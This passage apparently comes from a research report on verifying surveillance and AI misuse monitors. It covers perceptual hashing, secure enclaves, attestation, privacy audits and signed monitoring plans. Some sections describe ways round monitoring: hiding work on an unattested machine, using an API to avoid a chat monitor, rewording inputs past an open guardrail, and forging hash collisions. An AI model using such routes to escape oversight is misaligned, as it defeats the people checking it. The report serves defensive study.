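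Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that in a collection of a million ordinary face photos, about 0.06 per cent would share a code with a different picture. If Apple's list held a million similar images, a customer with 10,000 face photos would have about six false matches, well below the threshold of 30. A customer with 100,000 would have about 60, and the second hash and the human reviewer would then have to prevent a false report. Apple had said the chance of wrongly flagging an account was below one in a trillion per year, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no independent evaluation that confirmed it.

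### The list nobody could check

A more fundamental criticism was that the disguise that kept the abuse images secret would also have hidden anything else on the list. If a protest poster had been added under government pressure, every phone would have searched for it, and neither customers nor outside researchers could have detected the change.

Critics took this risk seriously for several reasons. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) describes how such a list would reach phones through ordinary software updates, and objects that the scan would search everyone without a warrant or suspicion. *Outside Looking In* (2022) warns that governments could exploit a tool built for one kind of content to find another, and cites some evidence that companies in China may already do so. Scheffler and Mayer (2023) report that civil society groups were especially worried about pressure from foreign governments.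 *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) raises the possibility that image matching on phones could also help track people in the physical world.

Publishing the list would not be safe. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) points out that if the hash has weaknesses, someone who obtained the list might partly reconstruct the abuse images from their codes. Apple therefore had a good reason to keep the list secret, but doing so also made its promise about the list's scope impossible to check.

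Apple withdrew the plan. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) quotes its August 2023 explanation that it could not have built the system without "ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices and that Apple has not disclosed what the software is now for.

### Three ways to verify a secret list

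Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed cryptographic methods that would let the public check such a system without seeing the list. They worked with Apple's protocol, and their methods address three different worries:

- **Who approved the list?** Outside groups certify that they approve its contents, and anyone can check the certification.
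- **Is a particular lawful picture on it?** The operator proves that it is not.
- **Has the system wrongly matched someone?** Users eventually receive a notice of any false match.

Certification works best if the groups are unlikely to give in to the same pressure, such as child-safety organisations in rival countries. A government would then have to influence all of them to add a protest poster. But the groups need to see the images behind the codes, and few organisations can lawfully hold abuse images, so the public has to trust those few.

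The second method doesn't require that trust, but someone has to know what to ask about. An opposition party could ask for proof that its campaign poster is not on the list, but it could not ask about a leaked photo it had never seen.

The two methods are stronger together because one can expose an attack that the other misses. Researchers have shown that people can imperceptibly alter a picture so that NeuralHash gives it the same code as a different picture. Someone could therefore alter a real abuse image to share the poster's code and add it to the database. The certifying groups would see an abuse image and approve it, but the operator could not prove that the poster's code was absent.

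Notices would let users challenge mistakes that they would otherwise never hear about. They might not reveal that someone had deliberately added a poster to the list of images being searched for, because that person would regard a match with it as correct. Users would also receive a notice only after a match, when someone may already have looked at their photos.

Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology cannot fully resolve whether people should trust the list or the software that uses it. The project's prototype code was last updated in December 2022, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. No major company appears to have adopted the methods.

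These issues would matter more if scanning became compulsory. Customers could have avoided Apple's scan by not storing their photos in iCloud, but the European Union has considered proposals to require detection on people's own devices, which users could not avoid that way. A credible law would need to specify who can test the list and its error rate. The European Commission's 2023 report on PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used perceptual hash, gave a false-match rate of at most one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced that figure to a 2019 report by one of the tool's developers, which does not explain how he reached it. In their own test on about 200,000 photos of faces, PhotoDNA produced one false match at a strict setting and 32 at a looser one.

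### When the match set is too broad

Private set intersection hides everything that does not match, but it does not limit what counts as a match. If the police list contained every phone number in the country, the intersection would be the entire set of phone records, so the protocol would protect nobody even if it worked correctly.

A warrant can be too broad in less obvious ways. Suppose a city has a million phones, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being near each of three banks during its robbery. On average, only one innocent phone would be near all three by chance. If investigators widened the time window until the chance rose to 5 per cent, there would be about 125. In a real city the number could be higher, because people who work near one bank may often pass the others. Each agency can see how many phones match before anyone learns whose they are, so it can delete its key if there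 are too many.

Very small lists are also dangerous. If an agency intersects the phones near a political meeting with a list containing one journalist's number, the result shows whether the journalist's phone was there. Officer Ayala's searches similarly matched one plate against every camera sighting in the database. A private search would have hidden other drivers' movements from him, but it would still have shown him where his partner's car had been.

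An auditor still has to check the lists, but this can involve far fewer personal records. Phone companies could sign the lists they supply so that no agency could add a number. The agencies could record each warrant, the size of each list and the number of matches in a tamper-evident log. The auditor could then look for lists with a single entry, unusually large lists and unexpected results, without learning the name of any bystander.

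### Why AI judgement is harder to hide

All these systems test whether two items are the same, which is unusually easy to do under encryption. Once the agencies have encrypted the phone numbers, an ordinary computer can sort the encrypted values and look for repeats.

Searching for similar items is harder than searching for exact matches. Trieu describes "fuzzy" private set intersection, which finds items within a set distance of each other, and presents new work meant to close the efficiency gap with exact matching. Apple's design avoided much of this problem by having NeuralHash turn similar pictures into equal codes, but this caused the errors that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured. AI search engines also look for similar items, by comparing lists of numbers that represent the meaning of documents.

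Asking an AI model whether a message suggests someone is planning an attack is harder still, because there is no list to match against. In principle, multi-party computation can run any program on hidden data, including a language model. But a model with seven billion weights performs roughly seven billion multiplications for each token it reads, and the parties would have to do each one under cryptographic protection. Trieu notes that even simple equality checks are resource-intensive in general-purpose multi-party computation.

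The checks on Apple's list do not transfer well to AI classifiers either. Outside groups can approve a list one image at a time, but they cannot review every message that an instruction such as "flag extremist content" would catch. A lab could prove that its classifier does not flag a particular sentence, but the classifier might still flag the same sentence with two words changed.

Monitors that want an AI model to judge the meaning of text therefore usually let the model read it unencrypted. The text's privacy depends on who controls the computer running the model and what data can leave it.

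## Running the monitor inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave lets an AI model process text on a computer whose owner cannot read that text, and an outsider can check the enclave's attestation before any data goes in. Apple, Meta and Google already run AI services for the public on this kind of hardware.

### From loading the code to sending the data

Take the AI lab that screens its users' conversations for attempts to make nerve agents, and suppose it promises that only a yes or a no will leave the machine. With an enclave, this would work as follows:

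1. **Measuring the code.** The chip hashes each piece of software as it loads, from the firmware that starts the machine to the screening program. Together the hashes form a hash chain, and its final code is the measurement.
2. **Encrypting the memory.** The processor encrypts everything it sends to the memory chips, with a key that stays inside the processor. The lab's administrators can see which parts of memory the program uses, but not what they contain.
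3. **Making a key pair.** The program generates a private key, which never leaves the enclave, and a matching public key.
4. **Signing the attestation.** The chip signs a report containing the measurement and the public key. The manufacturer built a unique secret into the chip, and its certificates confirm that the signature comes from a genuine one.
5. **Checking the report.** The user's phone verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the one expected for the published code.
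6. **Sending the data.** The phone encrypts the conversation with the public key from the report, so only the enclave can read it.

If the attestation report did not contain the enclave's public key, the lab could pair a genuine report with its own key and read everything the phone sent. The phone also needs to send a fresh random number and check that the report contains it, so that the lab can't reuse an old report from an enclave that somebody has since broken into.

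A measurement identifies a program but does not show what the program does. To learn that, someone has to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that the result has the same measurement. Few people will do this each time they connect. Tinfoil, a company that sells private access to AI models, has the code-hosting site GitHub build its software and record the expected measurement in a public log, which the customer's software checks. Tinfoil's build process always produces an identical file from the same source, so an auditor can rebuild the program and compare its measurement with the one in the log.

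An auditor can request the same report as a user. Gloria Z (2026) suggests in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a company could let an auditor request attestations from all its systems without showing the auditor any user's data. Auditors could use the same method to check whether a government was misusing AI for surveillance.

Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single application, and developers had to write software specially for them. Newer processors from AMD and Intel can protect a **confidential virtual machine**, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Existing programs can run in it with little change, but the auditor must also examine the whole operating system. Gloria Z recommends removing everything the task does not need, including remote login and tools for installing software.

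### Adding the GPU

Large AI models usually run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. A GPU is separate from the main processor and has its own memory, so an enclave on the main processor does not automatically protect data sent to the GPU. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI lab Anthropic, describes two solutions. One uses a GPU with its own encryption and attestation, such as Nvidia's H100. The other extends the main processor's enclave to include an ordinary GPU.

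With the H100, the main processor's enclave can decrypt a conversation and re-encrypt it before sending it to the GPU. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* explains how a customer can verify both chips with one check. At startup, software on the main processor checks the GPU's attestation and stops if the check fails. The measurement in the main processor's report covers that software, so a customer who verifies the report indirectly verifies the GPU too.

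The model's weights need a separate check because they load from disk after the processor has finished measuring. Tinfoil puts the root of a Merkle tree of the weights in a settings file that the measurement covers. The enclave checks every block it reads from disk against that root and rejects any that don't match. For a public model, anyone can recompute the root from the published weights.

An enclave can show which model assessed a conversation and what instructions the model had, and it needs far less computing than a zero-knowledge proof of the same facts.

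### What an attestation proves

An attestation proves that a particular program started on a genuine chip and that a particular key belongs to that program. It is the strongest available evidence for the program claim. It can also support the output claim, because an auditor who reads the program can see what it sends out.

Attestation does not prove that the program is lawful or that its instructions are within scope. An enclave could run a program that forwarded every conversation to the police, and the attestation would still be valid. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes that the monitor and the monitored party both sign the plan before an enclave runs it.

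The measurement also describes the program only at launch, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running system might change its behaviour without changing the measurement.

An attestation doesn't cover copies of the data held elsewhere. When a phone encrypts a conversation directly to an enclave, the company running the service never has a readable copy, but many organizations that run monitors already have readable copies of their data. If Flock moved its search engine into an enclave but kept readable pictures on its ordinary servers, an employee could still search those. An AI lab would have a similar problem if it put only its misuse classifier in an enclave. The model that answers the user also has to read the conversation, so the lab could copy the text from the servers running that model. To prevent this, both models need to run in enclaves, and the user's device needs to encrypt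 the conversation to them.

The operator could also start a second virtual machine beside the attested one and skip all monitoring there, which Gloria Z calls a "gaping hole" in the plan. The attested machine cannot detect the second one, so it cannot report it. Gloria Z writes mainly about treaties limiting the training of dangerous AI models, and calculates that an operator who hid 1 per cent of a 10,000-GPU data centre could reach one proposed training limit in about 100 days.

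Auditors could compare the declared work with the data centre's power use and network traffic, or pick declared tasks at random and have a separate enclave repeat them. These checks are better suited to finding a secret training run than secret surveillance. Running one extra classifier over a few thousand people's messages would use little power, and a random check of declared tasks would miss it because nobody would have declared it, which is the same gap as with the FBI's unlogged filter.

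### Private AI services in use

The services below use enclaves mainly to stop the provider from reading its users' data. Outsiders can check quite different things about each one.

| Service | Hardware | What the provider publishes | Checks for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple chips; since 2026 also Intel and Nvidia chips at Google | Program files, their measurements and some source code | None in the published design |
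| WhatsApp's Private Processing | AMD processors, Nvidia GPUs | Measurements, in a ledger held by a third party | A second model called "Output Guard" |
| Google's Private AI Compute | AMD processors, Google's own AI chips | Hashes of its server programs | Filters on the model's responses |
| Tinfoil | AMD or Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs | Source code, measurements and fingerprints of the models | Flags on chat responses only |

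iPhones use Apple's Private Cloud Compute for AI tasks that are too demanding for the phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone encrypts a request only to servers whose software measurements match a release in a public tamper-evident log. The servers have no remote login and no general-purpose logging, so Apple's engineers cannot read requests even during an outage. Requests also pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address. This makes it hard for an attacker who has broken into one server to steer a chosen person's requests to it.

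Apple promised to publish the program files for every version within 90 days of logging it, so a new version could run for up to three months before outsiders could examine it. It publishes source code for only some of the security-critical parts, so researchers have to work out what the rest does from compiled programs, which is slower. Apple gives them tools for this and pays for important findings.

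Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an assessment by a security company, pointed out that Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys", so a user who doubts Apple's claims about its software still has to trust its claims about the hardware. Apple reduced this problem in the version of Private Cloud Compute that it began extending to Google's data centres in June 2026. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the components there that would be most useful for stealing data must have attestations backed by at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every machine at Google that belongs to the service. According to Google Cloud, the software that hosts the service is open source. InfoQ (2026) reported that the extension was still a preview that summer and that Apple's own servers continued to run alongside it.

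Apple promises to use the data only to carry out the user's request. That promise leaves little room for a misuse monitor, and Apple's description of the design does not include one.

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta, its owner, cannot read them, but an AI model has to read a conversation to summarise it. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system in which the phone asks for an attestation, checks the measurement against a third party's ledger and then encrypts the request with a temporary key that Meta cannot access.

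Meta paid two security companies to examine the system, and heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 issues in their reports, 21 from NCC Group and 28 from Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 12 weeks of work and rates eight of its findings as high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes four of the main weaknesses:

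- The system loaded some settings after the chip had taken its measurement. A malicious insider could have used them to run other code, and the attestation would still have passed.
- The measurement left out tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. False tables could have exposed protected memory.
- The system accepted the chip's own report of which security updates it had, instead of checking AMD's signed certificate.
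- Attestations contained no random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one enclave could have reused its report indefinitely.

Meta fixed all four faults. Before launch it resolved 16 of the 28 issues fully and four partly, and it left eight minor ones with an explanation for each. Trail of Bits regards the faults as mistakes in the implementation, not in the idea of an enclave, but expects other companies to make the same ones. With three of the four, the phone would have received a valid attestation for a system that was not secure. The phone's check could not have found these faults, so a user who relies on attestation also relies on somebody having examined the system closely.

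NCC Group (2025) also reviewed "transparency proofs" covering the instructions given to WhatsApp's AI models. The review included the instructions for Output Guard, a model that presumably checks the summaries before users see them.

Google's Private AI Compute handles phone requests that need Google's larger models. It relies more on its operator's internal checks than Apple's or Tinfoil's service does. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review by NCC Group (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), traces the chain of trust. The phone's software contains a public key, and another Google system holds the matching private key. That system uses the private key only for servers that Google's central scheduler has approved. The scheduler checks the servers' attestations, so the phone relies on Google's check of its own servers.

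Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the company publishes hashes of the programs on its servers. These hashes do not show outsiders what the programs do. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations in later releases.

NCC Group's ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, which did not cover the AMD enclave platform or the phone apps. They found that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, and that data could be exposed only if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". They consider this unavoidable because Google builds the AI chips. The design would stop a Google employee who acted as Officer Ayala did. It would be much weaker against a government that ordered Google to add surveillance, because the company as a whole would then be acting.

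A separate set of enclaves checks each response for copyrighted material and compliance with Google's policies before the user receives it. This shows that a provider can screen a model's output without letting its staff read it.

Tinfoil publishes the source code of everything security-critical and lets customers verify each connection themselves. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* argues that if a government forced it to add a backdoor, the altered program would either fail the customer's check or appear in the public log. Somebody would still have to notice it in the log. By default, the customer's software accepts any properly logged release from the right source, so it would connect to a malicious release that Tinfoil had published openly. Customers can avoid this by specifying the exact release they trust, but Tinfoil still labels that feature a beta.

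Tinfoil's chat service also runs an automated monitor inside the enclave, which compares the model's responses with part of the company's acceptable use policy. If the monitor finds a violation, the enclave releases a one-bit flag and the conversation's ID number, but not the text or the type of violation. Tinfoil's *Privacy Policy* says that the company links the flag to the user's account and notifies the user, and that repeated violations can lead to a ban.

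This is very close to the nerve-agent example, but Tinfoil does not check requests that arrive through its API, the connection that other companies' software uses. Someone could therefore avoid the monitor by using the API. Tinfoil's staff also cannot read the conversation, so they cannot tell whether a flag was a mistake, and a user who wanted to appeal would have to show them the text. Even with the enclave, Tinfoil sees the time of each request, the user's internet address and how much text went in and out.

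Larger labs are interested in the same approach. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk from OpenAI, Tetali argues that enclaves and related tools can support strong safeguards without routine human access to users' data.

### Testing a model that nobody may see

Enclaves can also help when both sides have something to hide. An AI company may refuse to hand over its model for testing, while an auditor may refuse to reveal the test questions in case the company trains the model to pass them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system for this situation:

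1. The company and the auditor each check the enclave's attestation, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test.
2. The enclave runs the test and releases only an overall score. It also signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the statement in a tamper-evident log.
3. When a user later sends a question, another enclave loads the model and checks its hash against the log. The user gets the answer with a signed statement that it came from the model with that score.

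The researchers designed this for general safety tests, but an auditor could also use it to test a misuse classifier. The auditor could send in a secret set of messages, some about nerve agents and some about lawful political protest, and learn how often the classifier flagged each kind. The lab would not have to reveal the classifier, and the test would not involve any user's messages.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These enclaves had no GPU, so the model ran very slowly.

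| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, no GPU | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 per cent but more than doubled the cost, because it needed a larger machine. Running the model this way cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but that figure is for an ordinary processor outside an enclave. They expect GPUs with built-in enclave support to cost perhaps five times as much to use as ordinary GPUs. Compressing the model also lowered its accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58.9 to 51.4 per cent.

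Even the prototype's cost is trivial for an audit that runs once on a few hundred prompts. At these prices, 500 prompts of 200 tokens each would cost about six dollars. The cost would matter if the enclave had to answer every user's questions.

### Proving that a check ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a claim that users often cannot check. The developer of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, may say that a guardrail (a set of rules or a classifier that blocks unsafe output) screens everything the agent produces. But the developer might have switched the guardrail off, and will not publish the agent to prove otherwise.

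The system puts an open-source guardrail in an enclave, where the chip measures it. The developer then loads the private agent into the same enclave, and all of the agent's inputs and outputs must pass through the measured program. For each answer, the enclave signs a statement containing the program's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. A user can check the statement without seeing the agent.

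The user's check detected all 210 of the team's attempts to alter the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the answer. On average, the enclave made responses and checks take 34 per cent longer. Signing a statement took about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 0.005 seconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, but only 19 cents an hour.

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising this as proof of safety. In their tests, the content classifier caught 54 per cent of unsafe messages, and 41 per cent of the messages it marked as unsafe were harmless. A malicious developer can also study the open-source guardrail and find wording that gets past it. If the measured program has a flaw, the private agent may be able to bypass the guardrail altogether.

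In the experiments, the enclave held the code that called the classifier, but the classifier ran on an outside service. The proof therefore showed that the enclave had sent the message for checking, but the user had to trust the service to run the right model. Proving that the right model ran would require putting the classifier in an enclave as well.

The same problem affects any attested monitor whose code is public. An auditor needs to read the code, but a person planning misuse can read it too and practise evading the monitor. Flock keeps the criteria of its audit tool secret for this reason. A lab could reveal its classifier only to a trusted auditor and publish the measurement, but then everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

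### How far to trust the chip

Everything so far assumes that the chip's attestations are genuine. Anyone with the maker's signing keys could produce a valid attestation for any program without owning a chip. A user of Tinfoil therefore has to trust AMD or Intel, as well as Nvidia, and a user of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves has to trust Amazon, which also owns the machines. The problem is worse for a government's surveillance, because the government may have legal power over the chip maker.

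Running the same audit on chips from several makers helps with some of this. If a lab's test scores match on AMD, Intel and Amazon hardware, a forger would need to compromise all three. But as Schnabl and colleagues point out, the lab would have to send its confidential model to all three, and a single broken enclave could leak it. Apple instead requires two vendors' signatures on the same machine, which avoids sending the data to more places.

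Outsiders can check open-source software by rebuilding it and comparing the result, but they cannot easily confirm that a finished chip matches its design, and makers keep most designs secret. Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem with enclaves. Several projects, including OpenTitan, now publish designs for security chips, and some of this work has reached products such as Chromebooks. Open designs let outsiders look for mistakes or backdoors in the design, but they do not show what a factory made.

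Models that need many chips give auditors more to check. Gloria Z notes that the leading models are too large for a single enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the connections between AI chips outside the scope of their white paper, and Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology did not yet support several GPUs together. Google's service partly addresses this by having its servers check each other's attestations and encrypt the traffic between them. An auditor then has to examine those checks and the encryption too, and one unprotected link could expose the conversation.

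Enclaves are also vulnerable to side channels, which are clues that a computation gives off, such as how long it takes or which parts of memory it uses. Researchers have repeatedly used them to extract secrets from enclaves. Chipmakers can often fix a particular leak with an update, so an auditor needs to know which updates a chip has and reject chips that are out of date. Timing can also identify people. NCC Group found that the relay hiding users' addresses in Google's service might reveal them under certain conditions, though it rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that it is difficult to match a request to a person when many people are using the service at once.

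Enclaves offer less protection against someone who has physical access to the machine. Trail of Bits describes recently published physical attacks on AMD's and Intel's enclaves. AMD does not claim full protection against advanced physical attacks, and Meta responded by limiting which processors WhatsApp's system would trust.

Cloud companies can reduce the risk with locked cages and cameras, and Apple photographs the components of its servers in detail and seals the servers before installation. These precautions work when the machine's owner wants to keep intruders out. A police force or intelligence agency that ran an enclave in its own building would be both the owner and the party under audit, so it could tamper with the hardware. An auditor would have better evidence if an independent company held the machine, although the agency would then have to trust that company with its investigations.

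## Agreeing in advance what an audit may reveal

An enclave can prove which program ran, but people still have to decide what the program may reveal to an auditor. The output must be detailed enough to expose abuses without giving the auditor the surveillance data.

**Structured transparency** is a framework for setting limits on what an audit may reveal. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes it as enforcing rules, fixed in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. One of the paper's examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, whose handler learns whether a bag is safe and nothing else about its contents.

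### Five guarantees for one audit

Trask and colleagues identify three obstacles to sharing only the right information. Anyone who receives a copy can reuse it, which they call the copy problem. Useful facts come bundled with others, as when a driving licence shows a barman the customer's address as well as their age. Whoever supervises the sharing could also misuse the data, and every audit that relies on reading the records has this weakness. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds the edit problem, in which the recipient cannot tell whether the holder altered the information before passing it on.

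The framework divides the solution into five guarantees. Suppose a city's civilian commission wants to know how many licence plate searches last month cited a case number that does not exist. A program can count them by comparing the police search log with the list of cases.

- **Input privacy** means that whoever processes the data cannot read it. The program compares the log with the case list inside an enclave, so the commission sees neither.
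- **Output privacy** means that nobody can work backwards from the answer to the data. If the commission could ask about a single plate, the answer might show that police were interested in that car.
- **Input verification** means that the recipient can check where the data came from. The department could delete an officer's searches before loading the log, so the commission needs proof that the program used every entry under a root that witnesses have signed. The prosecutor's office could sign the case list.
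- **Output verification** means that the recipient can check the calculation. Attestation would expose a department that had substituted a program that always returned zero.
- **Flow governance** means that nobody can change these arrangements without the agreement of those who have a say in them. A new question might need approval from the department, the commission and a judge.

If any one guarantee is missing, the others may be worth little, as when a correctly attested program counts an edited log.

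OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* distinguishes between governance by one party, by consensus, where everyone has a veto, and by threshold, where a set number of parties must agree. Under consensus, the police department could block any awkward question, but if two of the three parties were enough, the commission and the judge could overrule it.

### A budget for answers

Answers that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the commission learns that 41 searches cited a false case number, then asks for the same count without Officer Smith's searches and gets 40. It then knows that Smith made one of them.

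**Differential privacy** prevents this by adding random noise to each answer, so that any answer is almost as likely whether or not a particular record is in the data. If the probability of some answer is *P* with the record and *Q* without it, the method guarantees that

P ≤ e^ε × Q

and the same with *P* and *Q* swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. When ε is 0.1, one record can make an answer at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. For a count, the usual noise at that setting has a standard deviation of about 14, so the commission might receive 52 and 33 instead of 41 and 40, and would learn nothing reliable about Smith.

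However, repeating a question averages out the noise. If the commission asked the same question 1,000 times, with fresh noise each time, the average answer would be accurate to within about half a search. The data holder therefore sets a **privacy budget**, a limit on the total of all the ε values. With a budget of 1, the commission could ask at most ten questions at 0.1 each.

This works well for measuring how common a problem is. An error of 14 barely matters in a count of 10,000 improper searches. It is much less useful for identifying who is responsible, because the noise is meant to hide individuals. To hide whether any one officer had abused the system, the noise would have to be large enough to cover all 179 of Ayala's searches. An auditor who found a high total would need separate permission to identify the officers involved.

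### What LinkedIn and Dailymotion allowed

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this kind of audit, has tested the framework on real companies. Its best-documented pilot grew out of the Christchurch Call, an agreement that New Zealand and France started after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 and live-streamed the attack. Governments and technology companies promised to examine whether algorithms steer people towards extremist content, but the companies worried about their users' privacy and their own trade secrets.

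The pilot ended in November 2023. According to a UK government catalogue entry, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, it gave four outside researchers access to records from LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion. PySyft is OpenMined's software for running an outsider's code on data the outsider cannot see. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how it worked at Dailymotion:

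1. The company loaded its records onto a secure server and gave the researchers mock data.
2. The researchers wrote their analysis using the mock data, then submitted the code with an explanation of what they wanted to know.
3. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and allowed the code to run.
4. The researchers received the results but never saw the records.

LinkedIn used a stricter limit on results. OpenDP, a project that builds software for differential privacy, reports that LinkedIn's data managers set a privacy budget for each query. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenMined staff, gives the fullest account of the findings.

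| | LinkedIn | Dailymotion |
|---|---|---|
| Records | About 70 million, each the top post in a user's feed for one session | 10 million video recommendations |
| Questions | Which industries get seen, and does the choice of algorithm affect job adverts? | Do some algorithms promote suggestive videos more, and how evenly do they spread recommendations? |
| Control | A privacy budget, which the software enforced | Staff approved each query |
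| Main findings | Technology, finance and legal posts appeared two to three times as often as those industries' share of US jobs would predict | The main algorithm recommended videos of every kind, while two others kept to the less suggestive ones |

The researchers also measured how concentrated the recommendations were. On Dailymotion's main algorithm, the top 10 per cent of videos received 75 per cent of recommendations. The equivalent share for LinkedIn's AI ranking was 25 per cent. Beers and Toner report that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content.

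The researchers obtained these findings about private systems without copying anything, but the findings are fairly mild. The industry figures may reflect who uses LinkedIn more than how its algorithm works. Dailymotion's suggestiveness score combined violent and sexual content, but none of the reported questions were about extremist content, the reason for the Christchurch Call.

The companies had the final say over the questions. A police department with the same power could approve a question about monthly totals and reject one about a particular officer. Beers and Toner recommend legislation as a backstop. They point to a proposed American law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to give information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

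The pilot also protected the companies' data better than it protected the researchers from being misled. Safeguards against a company deleting records or swapping the audited model for another appear in Beers and Toner's list of possible future features, so the researchers had to trust that the loaded records were complete. Accounts of the privacy protection differ. The catalogue entry describes differential privacy on all queries, while Wagh and colleagues write that Dailymotion chose manual approval instead.

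Because the researchers could not see the real data directly, they also had to send repeated requests to work out what it looked like. LinkedIn's mock data was small and tidy, with few outliers, whereas the real data had many. Mock data like this would seriously hamper a surveillance audit, because the abuse is often in the outliers. If mock search logs showed every officer searching a plate once or twice, an auditor would have no reason to write a program that looked for 124 searches of the same plate.

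### When the auditor has secrets too

A company that approves every question also learns what the auditor suspects. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people often overlook evaluators' privacy, and that without it the evaluators' independence and results are hard to trust. If a commission had to submit a query about Officer Ayala to his department, a friendly supervisor could warn him.

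OpenMined has tried to protect both sides with enclaves. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic supplied a model and the UK AI Safety Institute supplied biology questions, and the enclave would run only code that both had approved. The evaluation took under two hours. But the model was GPT-2, which has been public since 2019, and the questions were public too, so neither side risked exposing anything secret.

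The first test with real secrets came in August 2026, when the auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite using unpublished prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the testers could not see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. According to Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, testers had previously relied on contracts and promises not to log their prompts. The enclaves ran in Google's cloud, so Google controlled the machines used to test its model.

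Hidden questions are more dangerous when the enclave holds personal records instead of a model. A hidden test prompt about biology doesn't invade anyone's privacy, but a hidden question put to a database of conversations could be a search for one person. The other side has to approve the question, or both sides need a third party they trust to judge it.

### A language model as the third party

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues propose giving that role to an AI model. They start with a classic puzzle in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The two people agree on a model, a prompt, the allowed input from each person (a whole number) and the allowed output (only the word "first" or "second"). Each then enters their number privately.

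The arrangement depends on three conditions. The model must remember nothing between uses. Information must enter and leave only by the agreed routes, and both people must be able to verify this. The model must also be good enough at the task.

Cryptography already solves the millionaires' puzzle, and with firmer guarantees than a model can offer. A model becomes useful when nobody can write the question as an exact formula, such as whether a conversation asks for help making a nerve agent. But privacy and accuracy then depend partly on how the model behaves, not only on mathematics. Shumailov and colleagues accept that some of this weakness is permanent, because ordinary language is too imprecise to define a correct answer exactly.

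They also found existing hardware inadequate. In their 2025 assessment, Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips did not guarantee that a model would retain nothing from one job when it started the next, so an operator might have to switch the chip off and on again between jobs.

### A Plan that both sides sign

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, presented in 2026, turns this idea into a protocol for AI labs that monitor their customers' conversations. The lab and the customer both sign a Plan that specifies the input data, every step of the analysis and the permitted outputs. An openly available model then carries out the Plan inside an attested enclave. If the lab wants to look for something new, both sides have to sign again.

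The lab stores the conversations encrypted with a key that only the enclave holds, so the lab's staff cannot browse them. Storing them lets the monitor examine a whole series of messages, which matters because someone might split a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces. Customers who have negotiated zero data retention would have less privacy under this arrangement, since the records would exist and a broken enclave could expose them.

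In the researchers' worked example, an invented lab called OpenBrain wants to ask questions about the messages of a user called Alice. Their Plan has four steps:

1. **Scope check.** The model compares OpenBrain's proposed instruction with the published monitoring policy and answers "valid" or "invalid". If the instruction is invalid, the process stops before anything reads Alice's messages.
2. **Query.** The model applies the approved instruction to the messages.
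3. **Personal-data filter.** A fixed program scans the result for text that looks like personal information, and blocks any result that covers fewer people than an agreed minimum.
4. **Policy check.** A last check compares the result with the policy, and OpenBrain sees the result only if it passes.

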